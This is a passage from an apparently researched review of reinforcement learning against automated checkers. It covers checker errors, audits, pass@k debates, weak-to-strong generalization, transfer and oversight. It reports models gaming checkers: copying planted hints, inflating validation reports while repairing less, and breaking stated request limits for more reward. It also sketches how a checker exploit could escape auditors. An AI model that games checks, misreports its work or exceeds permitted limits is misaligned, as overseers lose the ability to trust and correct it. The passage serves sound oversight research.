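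A checker that checked only whether the final decision was right caused a different problem. Every answer soon passed, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps, and the true score ended at 0.714. The same problem could affect any answer key used for work in which the reasoning matters.

Other large faults did no clear damage. When the researchers deleted a rule from the checker's copy of the policy, the checker's scores were well below the true ones, but the model still reached 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs. GRPO and similar methods compare answers within a group, so a checker that scores much too low can still train the model well if it ranks the answers roughly correctly.

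Noise was more harmful than Plesner and colleagues' results might suggest. Misreading each cited feature with 15% probability lowered the true score to 0.678. But with ten features, about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading (1 − 0.85¹⁰), so this was far more noise than reversing 15% of whole groups.

Before training, the researchers also estimated how often each checker would prefer the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements predicted the kind of failure. For the same amount of misranking, a checker that scored too high did more than twice as much damage as one that scored too low. This gives some support to Leike's policy of rejecting work that a model can't justify, although other researchers have found false negatives more damaging in school mathematics.

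The size of the damage did not replicate. In the original experiments, the checker that ignored unnecessary features lowered the true score by 0.218. In ten runs with other software and settings, it lowered the score by between 0.017 and 0.096, and only seven of those losses were clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none worked. Since all ten runs showed a loss, the direction of the effect seems fairly reliable in this task.

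### Detecting accepted errors

All these studies had a better checker available to reveal the errors. Moya and colleagues prove that without one, or a similar source of information, training records can't reveal them. Two situations could have the same checker, problems and starting model, yet every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds the same way and produces the same records, apart from chance. Any monitor that uses only those records must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both situations.

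For the same reason, no adjustment to training is guaranteed to help. Suppose an adjustment makes one group of accepted answers rarer and another more common. It helps if the first group is wrong and does harm if the second is, but the records are the same in both cases. A drift penalty, which keeps the model close to its original mix of answers, has the same limitation. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a strong penalty prevented training from suppressing accepted errors that occurred in only one problem, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

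The theorem assumes that a monitor knows nothing about correctness except what the checker reports. This is usually too pessimistic, because people who read the records tend to know more. The Qwen team's reviewer, for example, already knew that looking up the original fix was cheating. Someone has to supply such knowledge, because collecting more of the checker's verdicts won't provide it.

Moya and colleagues use audits to check whether particular accepted answers are really correct. Their correction makes the audited errors less likely, after removing any part of the adjustment that would change the overall pass rate. If the checker accepts every correct answer, probability taken from accepted errors has to go to correct answers.

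They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace each digit in a sequence according to a rule, but the checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a wrong sequence that ended in the right two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepted and 40% answers that it rejected.

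With ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed the checker but only 2.2% were correct. If the model began with roughly the mixture it had learned from, about half of its accepted answers would have been correct at the start, so training strongly amplified the checker's error. This fits Li and colleagues' hypothesis, since copying the hint works on every prompt. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and applied their correction, 97.2% of answers were correct. When they audited a random quarter of accepted answers, 95.2% were correct.

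Partial audits probably worked so well because the errors were alike, so learning not to copy one hint helped the model avoid copying others. Scattered errors would be harder to correct and, if rare, harder to find. If 9% of accepted answers are wrong, an auditor who checks 100 at random will almost certainly find at least one error. If one in a thousand is wrong, she has about a 90% chance of finding none.

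The audits in this experiment were also always right, because a program could check every digit. A supervisor who audits work beyond her own ability will sometimes approve an error. Moya and colleagues leave to future work the question of how to correct training when the audits are imperfect.

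## Whether the checker creates ability or selects what the base model already had

The fourth premise of the optimistic argument is that training against a checker does more than bring out abilities the base model already had. If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, RLVR may only teach it to solve that problem more often. It would then be misleading to say that a weak verifier had trained a strong generator, because most of the strength would have come from earlier training on text.

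### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers try to separate the two possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. With a success rate of 0.1%, pass@256 is about 23%.

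Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance on one to 60% but lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. If RLVR only makes existing successes more frequent, the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows, whereas if RLVR adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead on problems the base model practically never solves.

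### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as k increased. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. When Yue and colleagues ran the training themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling.

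They also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model stayed well above its base model across the whole range of k. So pass@k can detect new ability, which makes its failure to detect any after RLVR more informative.

The base models' recovery fits the filter that Li and colleagues describe, in which training makes accepted answers more common without changing their proportions relative to one another. The filter doesn't explain why the trained models fell behind, though. Yue and colleagues suspected that the trained models' answers had become too uniform, but sampling with more randomness to vary them only partly closed the gap.

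Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3 4B, on 120 AIME problems. RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at k = 256 the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. To see where the gain came from, they had the base model write the answers but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next token (a word or part of a word) differed. They replaced about 4% of tokens this way, which recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1.

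Simply making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain from training. But a rule that inserted "Wait", another word the trained model often uses, cut accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. The trained model had learned when to stop and check, which a fixed rule couldn't reproduce.

The 4% figure understates the change. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model made about 250 choices in each. Using the base model's top choice at the same kind of position recovered much less of the gain. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems at k = 256, clearly more than the trained model alone, although its lead over the base model could be chance. RLVR had therefore taught the trained model something useful that didn't show up in its own pass@256.

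*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the selection view. It concludes that RLVR changes which outputs a model produces but doesn't reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

### Reports of gains beyond the base model

Liu, Diao and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's limits if the training is long and carefully controlled. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) relays the related criticism that many studies stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has time to find new ways of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' model came from step 460, so the criticism may apply to it. But Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell steadily during training, which one would not expect if more training were enough.

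Long training is also unstable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose scores on programming problems dropped sharply when the researchers continued it. They recovered by restarting the optimizer and resetting the reference model, which the drift penalty uses to measure how far the trained model has moved. After a reset, the penalty no longer keeps the model close to the original base model, so repeated resets can take it much further away than a run without resets would.

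A more basic obstacle is that, in mathematics, a model has to find a correct answer by itself before the checker can reward it. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every sampled answer fails. Systems that learn Go by playing against themselves don't have this difficulty, because one side wins even when both play at random. Their skill can't have been present at the start, so learning from outcomes alone can create ability.

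Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this with help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they found problems that their model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on the stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied ordinary GRPO. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases. Models trained with the new method solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded.

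This shows that a model can exceed its base model's measured limit, but it doesn't show that the checker caused the improvement. The stronger model supplied the missing solutions, and the main comparison doesn't include a model that received those solutions without the reinforcement learning. The average for ordinary RLVR also hides large differences between models. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, a higher score than the new method achieved, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

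*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates ability by improving small steps that the model can already take, until it can combine them into solutions that the base model never produced. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 60% of the time, independently. It solves the problem in 0.6% of attempts, so its pass@256 is 79%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 60% of the time. If the problem takes twenty steps instead, the base model solves it about once in 27,000 attempts and has a pass@256 below 1%, while the trained model solves it 36% of the time.

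Each step improves by the same amount in both problems, but pass@256 would suggest that training selected existing ability on the shorter problem and created new ability on the longer one. Part of the dispute may therefore come from which problems researchers choose. However, the model would have to learn the steps from shorter problems, because it would almost never get a reward on the longer one.

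### What pass@k can and cannot show

A correct final answer may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so one random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. With 1,024 random guesses, the chance that at least one is right rises to 64%. Guessing probably helps base models more than trained ones, because base models' answers vary more. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 9.4 different final answers per 16 attempts from the base model and 8.0 from the trained one.

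Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck doesn't seem to explain the result, although the AIME sample is tiny. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing, though a weak test suite may still accept a faulty program.

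*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counters that biases from earlier training can lead a base model to the right answer through wrong reasoning. If so, RLVR could improve a model's reasoning without raising pass@k. To detect this, researchers have to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) did so with scheduling problems with only one best sequence of activities, so a program could check both the sequence and whether the model had sorted the activities correctly.

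Measurements of the base model also vary widely between studies. Zhang and colleagues put the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B's base model at 68.3% on AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Cai and colleagues' figures for the model they call Qwen3-8B were 23.3% for 2024 and 12.2% for 2025. They may have used a different version of the model, a different prompt or a shorter limit on answers. An apparent gain beyond the base model could therefore simply mean that the researchers underestimated the base model.

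A finite number of failures cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. A model with a 1% success rate still has about an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Language models give every possible text some probability, however small, so a base model with unlimited attempts would eventually produce any proof. In that sense, it is trivially true that training selects from what the base model could already do. But if the base model would need a trillion attempts and the trained model needs two, training has created the ability for all practical purposes.

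When a system solves an open problem, a proof checker can confirm the proof, and the system can't have memorized the answer. But the checker can't show which stage of training made the proof possible. To find that out, someone would have to give the base model the same problem and a similar number of attempts.

### Improvement from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence for selection in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the checker's verdicts with random ones. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on these random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the improvement from correct rewards doesn't seem to require a checker.

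The effect depends heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. They describe three competing explanations. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to GRPO's cap on updates, which can strengthen habits the model already favors, in Qwen's case reasoning in the style of computer code.

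Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8%. On a benchmark the model hadn't seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third explanation is that stronger models write fewer wrong answers, so random rewards do them less harm. Supporters of this explanation calculate that the cap's effect is too small to matter, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family.

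Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems to try to rule out memorized tests. They took two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its general training on text and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective material. Both versions then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With answers from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference between the two versions' gains must come from the models themselves.

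In its best run, the later version went from 13.5% to 80%. Nobody could pick out that run without knowing the right answers, so the much smaller averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards can do.

Mao and colleagues also compared two versions of the model that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. A supervisor who tests a model only before training could easily underestimate what training will bring out.

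These results make some earlier evidence harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated more reversed rewards than Llama-3.1-8B, but that may reflect the models more than the verifier's quality. Anyone who claims that a weak verifier trained a strong model should also report how much the same model improves with random rewards.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Research on weak-to-strong generalization starts by assuming selection. The strong model already has the relevant ability from its earlier training, and researchers ask whether a less capable teacher can bring it out. Burns and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2023, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes its three steps:

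1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its score is the weak performance.
2. Use the small model to label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. The large model's score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the distance to the ceiling the large model covers despite its teacher's mistakes:

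$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, errors included, would have a PGR of zero, and one that did worse would have a negative PGR.

Leike's first experiment used this method, and the students beat their teachers on standard language tasks but barely beat them at predicting people's preferences. Burns and colleagues also proposed an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its predictions, so that it sometimes overrules the teacher. This helps if the student is right more often than the teacher when they disagree, but it makes the problem worse if the student is confidently wrong.

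Later work shows how much the result depends on conditions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on pictures corrupted in 19 ways, and the student did worse than its weak teacher on 11 of the 19 corruptions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) tested models on interactive tasks that take many actions. The strong models consistently beat their weak teachers but recovered at most 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance.

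More training can also hurt. In a small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with 75 labelled examples fitted them perfectly but ended up no better than its teacher, while one with 2,000 surpassed its teacher. With 20,000 examples, the student surpassed its teacher early and then got worse as training continued. A supervisor without correct labels would find it hard to know when to stop training.

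*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the teacher and student are closer in size. That is discouraging for oversight, where the gap in ability could be very large. In the same experiments, however, larger students made better use of a weak teacher, so a growing gap may both help and hurt.

A student trained on a weak teacher's labels has to ignore some of them, because copying them all would reproduce the teacher's mistakes. A model trained against an exact checker never has to depart from the checker's results on the condition being checked, so the checker doesn't limit how far the model can improve on that condition. The success of RLVR therefore doesn't show that models can learn to correct a mistaken supervisor. Nor do the mixed results on weak-to-strong generalization show that exact checkers will stop working as models improve.

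PGR also requires correct labels, both to score the models and to train the ceiling model. Researchers have these labels only for tasks that somebody can already do or check, so they can't measure PGR directly on the tasks where they most need it.

### What each answer would mean for a supervisor

If checkers mostly select, the base model must already produce the good behavior fairly often. If a model produces a sound research plan once in 10,000 attempts and training samples eight plans at a time, only about one group in 1,250 will contain a sound plan to reward. A supervisor would first have to teach the behavior, for instance with worked examples, which nobody may be able to write for superhuman work. But the base model would also help her predict what training will do. Zhang's earlier check, which predicted accepted errors by counting those the base model already made, depends on this.

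If training against a checker creates ability, a supervisor could get work from the generator that no person or earlier model could have demonstrated to it. The checker's condition would then be the main constraint on what the generator learns. Examining the base model would be much less reassuring, because the trained model could satisfy the condition in ways the base model never tried.

The published comparisons favor selection, but they mainly cover models of up to 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs were short. These comparisons are weak evidence about the strongest current systems, whose developers can train much larger models for much longer.

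Combining familiar steps into something new may be the hardest case to supervise. Suppose that exploiting a flaw in a checker takes twenty steps, and that the base model takes each one 60% of the time. It would complete the exploit about once in 27,000 attempts, so an auditor who read 1,000 attempts would have less than a 4% chance of seeing it. If training on legitimate tasks then taught the model to take each step 95% of the time, it could complete the exploit in more than a third of its attempts.

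## Whether ability and conduct carry over to tasks without an exact checker

Training against exact checkers could help supervisors even on tasks that lack one, if what a model learns on checkable tasks carries over. The fifth premise of the optimistic argument partly depends on this carryover. Ability and conduct need separate evidence, because a model could get better at planning research without becoming more honest about the results.

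### The analogy with training on text

In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued that ability does carry over. He compared reinforcement learning to early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text, which he remembers as mostly fan fiction, and improving at that text didn't help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as developers move from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

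Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His one fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel suggested that this showed a lack of confidence in generalization. Amodei replied that he was "almost sure" it would work, because models were already generalizing substantially from verifiable tasks to others. If generalization fell short, he expected AI systems to do all the verifiable work and some of the rest.

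The analogy with GPT-2 is weaker than it looks, because GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web that included many of the kinds of text it later had to produce, such as novels, plans and legal opinions. A collection of tasks with exact checkers never includes a task without one, however large it grows. Amodei also counts subjective rewards, such as human feedback, as part of reinforcement learning, which makes his forecast more plausible but means it doesn't depend on exact checkers alone.

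*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with Amodei but predicts that models will do less well on tasks unlike those they trained on. It adds that if you count the parts of a task separately, more work is verifiable than people might think.

In a direct reply to Amodei, Bowkis and colleagues accept that models perform well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. But people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on human feedback, or on the models' critiques of their own work. They think this training explains the models' skill better than transfer from checkable tasks does, and they don't expect it to work where human judgement is systematically flawed.

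It is hard to tell from a released model whether an ability transferred from training on reasoning tasks or came from other training. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1's creative writing as evidence of transfer, since most of that model's reinforcement learning was on reasoning tasks. But the rest of its training could also have improved its writing. Researchers have to vary one part of the training at a time to find out which part was responsible.

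### From mathematics to law and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the models they had been trained from, on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning" (mainly law, finance and medicine). Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 percentage points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive tests.

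Results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models did worse after training than before, even in the fields they had trained on. Outside those fields, one model gained 24 points, while a smaller model from the same family lost 23.

Because these models also differed in how they had been trained, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one field. None improved significantly on the other two fields taken together. Training on mathematics improved programming scores but lowered scores on the knowledge-intensive tests. Training on knowledge-intensive questions improved mathematics scores but also lowered scores on the knowledge-intensive tests, so the training questions may have been poorly chosen. When they repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and a small but statistically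 significant 1.41 points elsewhere, which makes the negative result look less general.

Transfer is unpredictable even between fields with exact checkers. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made models worse at programming, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained on games did poorly at the games but improved by 21.8% at algebra.

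Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer an explanation for these conflicting results. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model's score rose while the other's fell.

They then compared the Qwen model's strategies before and after training, using 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used one of them, binary search, in all 16 attempts. About 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy that the base model had not used in its 16 attempts. But these strategies may not be new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not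 appearing in 16 attempts.

Their theory treats each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In an idealized limit, training keeps only the strategies with the most support from related training problems. It leaves those strategies in their original proportions, much as Li and colleagues' filter does with accepted answers. If the model always executes its strategy correctly, its chance of success on a new task becomes

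$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{valid}) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(\text{kept and valid})}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{kept})}$$

where a valid strategy is one that works on the new task. Suppose a model approaches legal questions with four strategies, which it uses 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and training on mathematics keeps the first and third. Those two now account for 67% and 33% of its answers. If only the third strategy works on legal questions, the success rate rises from 20% to 33%. If only the second works, the rate falls from 30% to zero. The model's mathematics scores would be the same in both cases.

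Real training doesn't reach this limit, but the theory explains how training on the same problems could help one model and harm another. The outcome also depends on the strategies each model starts with. The theory also allows for large gains on unfamiliar tasks. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%. The share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

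Most of this evidence concerns transfer from one kind of checkable task to another. Even on legal and medical tests, Hu and colleagues scored models' answers against known ones.

### Conversation with and without a checker

Conversation has no answer key. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training against a checker improves it anyway. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies were rewarded for matching known answers. Others got their rewards from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, which never saw a correct answer. For the conversation tests, another language model compared each answer with a rival system's. The scores are percentages:

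| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, known answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, known answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
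| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on math problems with known answers raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, although conversation played no part in the reward. This supports Amodei's claim, but some of the gain may come from basic habits that base models often lack, such as answering the question and stopping.

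But training on conversation with a reward model raised the score to 61.2%. General-Reasoner-4B scored only 30.3%, even though it had trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers. These results fit Bowkis and colleagues' explanation that skill at tasks like writing comes mainly from feedback on similar tasks.

The reward model might have an unfair advantage, because it and the judging model could both score long or heavily formatted answers higher. Yin and colleagues checked this with a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting. Conversation training's lead over mathematics training fell only from 15.2 points to 14.2. The reward model and the judging model could still both favor other features that have little to do with quality.

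More surprisingly, conversation training with a reward model improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics with an answer key. The answer key's clearest advantage was on the difficult AIME problems, where the score was 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for the reward model. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already contain information about correctness. Or the base model may have needed very little information to improve, since even random rewards had greatly improved an earlier Qwen model. In either case, the checker's exactness contributed little to most of these gains.

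### Substitutes for an exact checker

If transfer from checkable tasks is limited, developers can try to train directly on tasks without an exact checker. One approach keeps a reference answer but drops the program that compares answers with it. In *RLPR* (2025), the model reasons about a question, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the words of the reference answer. Reasoning that leads toward the reference answer gets a higher reward, even if the model would have worded its own answer differently. This allows training in fields where answers are hard to compare by program. But someone still has to supply the reference answer, so the method can't train a model on problems nobody has solved.

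Another approach divides the judgement into smaller ones. With a rubric, a learned judge scores an answer on a list of criteria, such as whether medical advice names the right drug and warns about its side effects. A critic can narrow the check further by naming the error it rates most likely, so that a person or program has to check only that error. Both methods are vulnerable to reward hacking. A model can satisfy the wording of a criterion while giving a useless answer, as happened with IFBench, and an error that the critic doesn't name may go unchecked.

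Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed Weaver, a method that combines the verdicts of many weak verifiers. It first converts every score to a verdict of correct or incorrect and drops the least useful verifiers. It then estimates how accurate each remaining verifier is from how often they agree with one another, and uses those estimates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct.

A simplified case with three verifiers shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose each votes +1 for correct and −1 for incorrect, is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and errs independently of the others. If verifier i has accuracy a<sub>i</sub>, the average product of two verifiers' votes is

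$$\mathbb{E}[v_i v_j] = b_i b_j, \qquad \text{where } b_i = 2a_i - 1$$

With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, the values of b are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the three average products are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Anyone can calculate these products from the votes alone, without knowing which answers are correct. The first verifier's accuracy then follows:

$$b_1^2 = \frac{(b_1 b_2)(b_1 b_3)}{b_2 b_3} = \frac{0.24 \times 0.12}{0.08} = 0.36$$

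So b<sub>1</sub> is 0.6, assuming the verifier is better than chance, and its accuracy is 80%.

The calculation fails badly if verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose all three are 60% accurate, but the first two always vote the same way. The average products are then 1, 0.04 and 0.04, and the formula estimates the first two verifiers' accuracy at 100% and the third's at 52%. The method would therefore give full weight to the duplicated vote and almost none to the independent one. This is a serious concern for oversight by AI systems, since the leading AI judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey were far from independent.

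Weaver nevertheless did well on standard tests. It reached 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 45.5% for a majority vote among Llama 3.3 70B's answers. Weaver averaged 87.7% across its four benchmarks, one point above OpenAI's o3-mini.

Weaver does need some correct labels, because its developers use 1% of the data to decide how to convert scores into verdicts. A supervisor would need a source for those labels. Weaver also only selects among answers and doesn't train the generator. Its developers mention training generators with its verdicts as future work, so these results don't show whether Weaver would stay accurate if a generator learned to exploit it.

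Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use an even simpler signal: the probability a second model assigns to the words of the first model's answer. The lower that probability, the more likely the answer is to be wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model assigned lower probability to a wrong answer than to a right one about 73% of the time. Using the first model's own uncertainty to tell them apart worked only 59% of the time.

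On that test, how well the signal worked was unrelated to how much better the second model was. Gorbett and Jana take this to mean that a different kind of model can help even if it isn't more capable. But in all the pairs they selected for their main results, the second model was at least somewhat more accurate than the first, whereas a supervisor of a superhuman system would be less capable than the system.

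### Errors that are harder to detect

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how verification changes as the generator improves. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge solutions from all 15. The problems had known answers, which the judges didn't see.

Judges recognized most correct solutions whichever model had written them, but they missed more of the stronger models' errors. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggest that this is because weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easy to notice, while strong models tend to make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently.

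Faulty answer keys could explain part of the decline, because some of the strong model's supposed errors may be correct solutions that were marked wrong. But for this to explain most of the decline, almost nine in ten of those supposed errors would have to be correct, assuming the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and still catches 68% of real errors.

The decline would greatly weaken training. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions from both generators, the weaker generator is right 40% of the time, and the stronger is right 80% of the time:

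| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before judging | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 32% | 83% |
| Correct among accepted solutions | 65% | 81% |
| Youden index | 0.58 | 0.07 |

The judge adds 25 points to the weaker generator's accuracy but only one to the stronger generator's. In Rad and colleagues' theory, training still moves in the right direction at a Youden index of 0.07, but learning becomes very slow. A small additional weakness that the generator could exploit might reverse that direction.

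Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a stronger judge, improved the selection of answers from a strong generator little more than a 7-billion-parameter model did. Judges often solve a problem themselves and compare the results, so on hard problems they also reject correct solutions because their own are wrong. This counts against Leike's hope that an assistant about as capable as the generator will be enough, at least for judges that only read a solution and give a verdict. The generators also had not been trained to fool these judges.

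### Breaking rules to do better work

Conduct can get worse even when the reward accurately measures the work. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated office tasks in which it could finish the job within the rules but get more reward by breaking them. In one task, the model completed computing jobs with a limited number of requests to an outside service. The reward measured how much work it completed, and there was no penalty for exceeding the limit stated in the instructions.

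Before training, the model broke the limit on requests in 27.1% of attempts. After training on the reward alone, it did so in 75.0%. The share of the real work it completed rose from 0.675 to 0.908. When the model had permission to make more requests, that share also rose, from 0.834 to 0.999. An evaluator who measured only the finished work would have seen a more capable model in both cases.

This differs from most reward hacking in earlier experiments because the extra work was real. Shen also included a more familiar case, in which the model repaired software and the reward depended on its validation reports. Training brought the reported scores close to the maximum, while the model did less actual repair.

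Shen trained one version on a mixture in which rule-breaking was profitable in only 25% of the tasks. Early on, it broke the rules for profit in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% for a version trained only on tasks where rule-breaking was profitable. But after 128 updates, the first version's rate reached 97.9%. So developers who find that a small share of their training tasks reward misconduct can't assume the effect will stay small.

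To discourage violations, Shen subtracted a fixed penalty, λ, from the reward whenever the record of an attempt contained one. If the best rule-abiding attempt earns 0.7 and the best rule-breaking one earns 1.0, obeying earns more once λ exceeds 0.3. Shen set it at 1. A model trained with this penalty from the start broke the limit in 8.3% of attempts and finished the job without breaking any rule in 91.7%, compared with 72.9% before training. It also used additional requests when it had permission, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid them. Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break the rules helped less, as with Lu and colleagues' late repairs to test suites.

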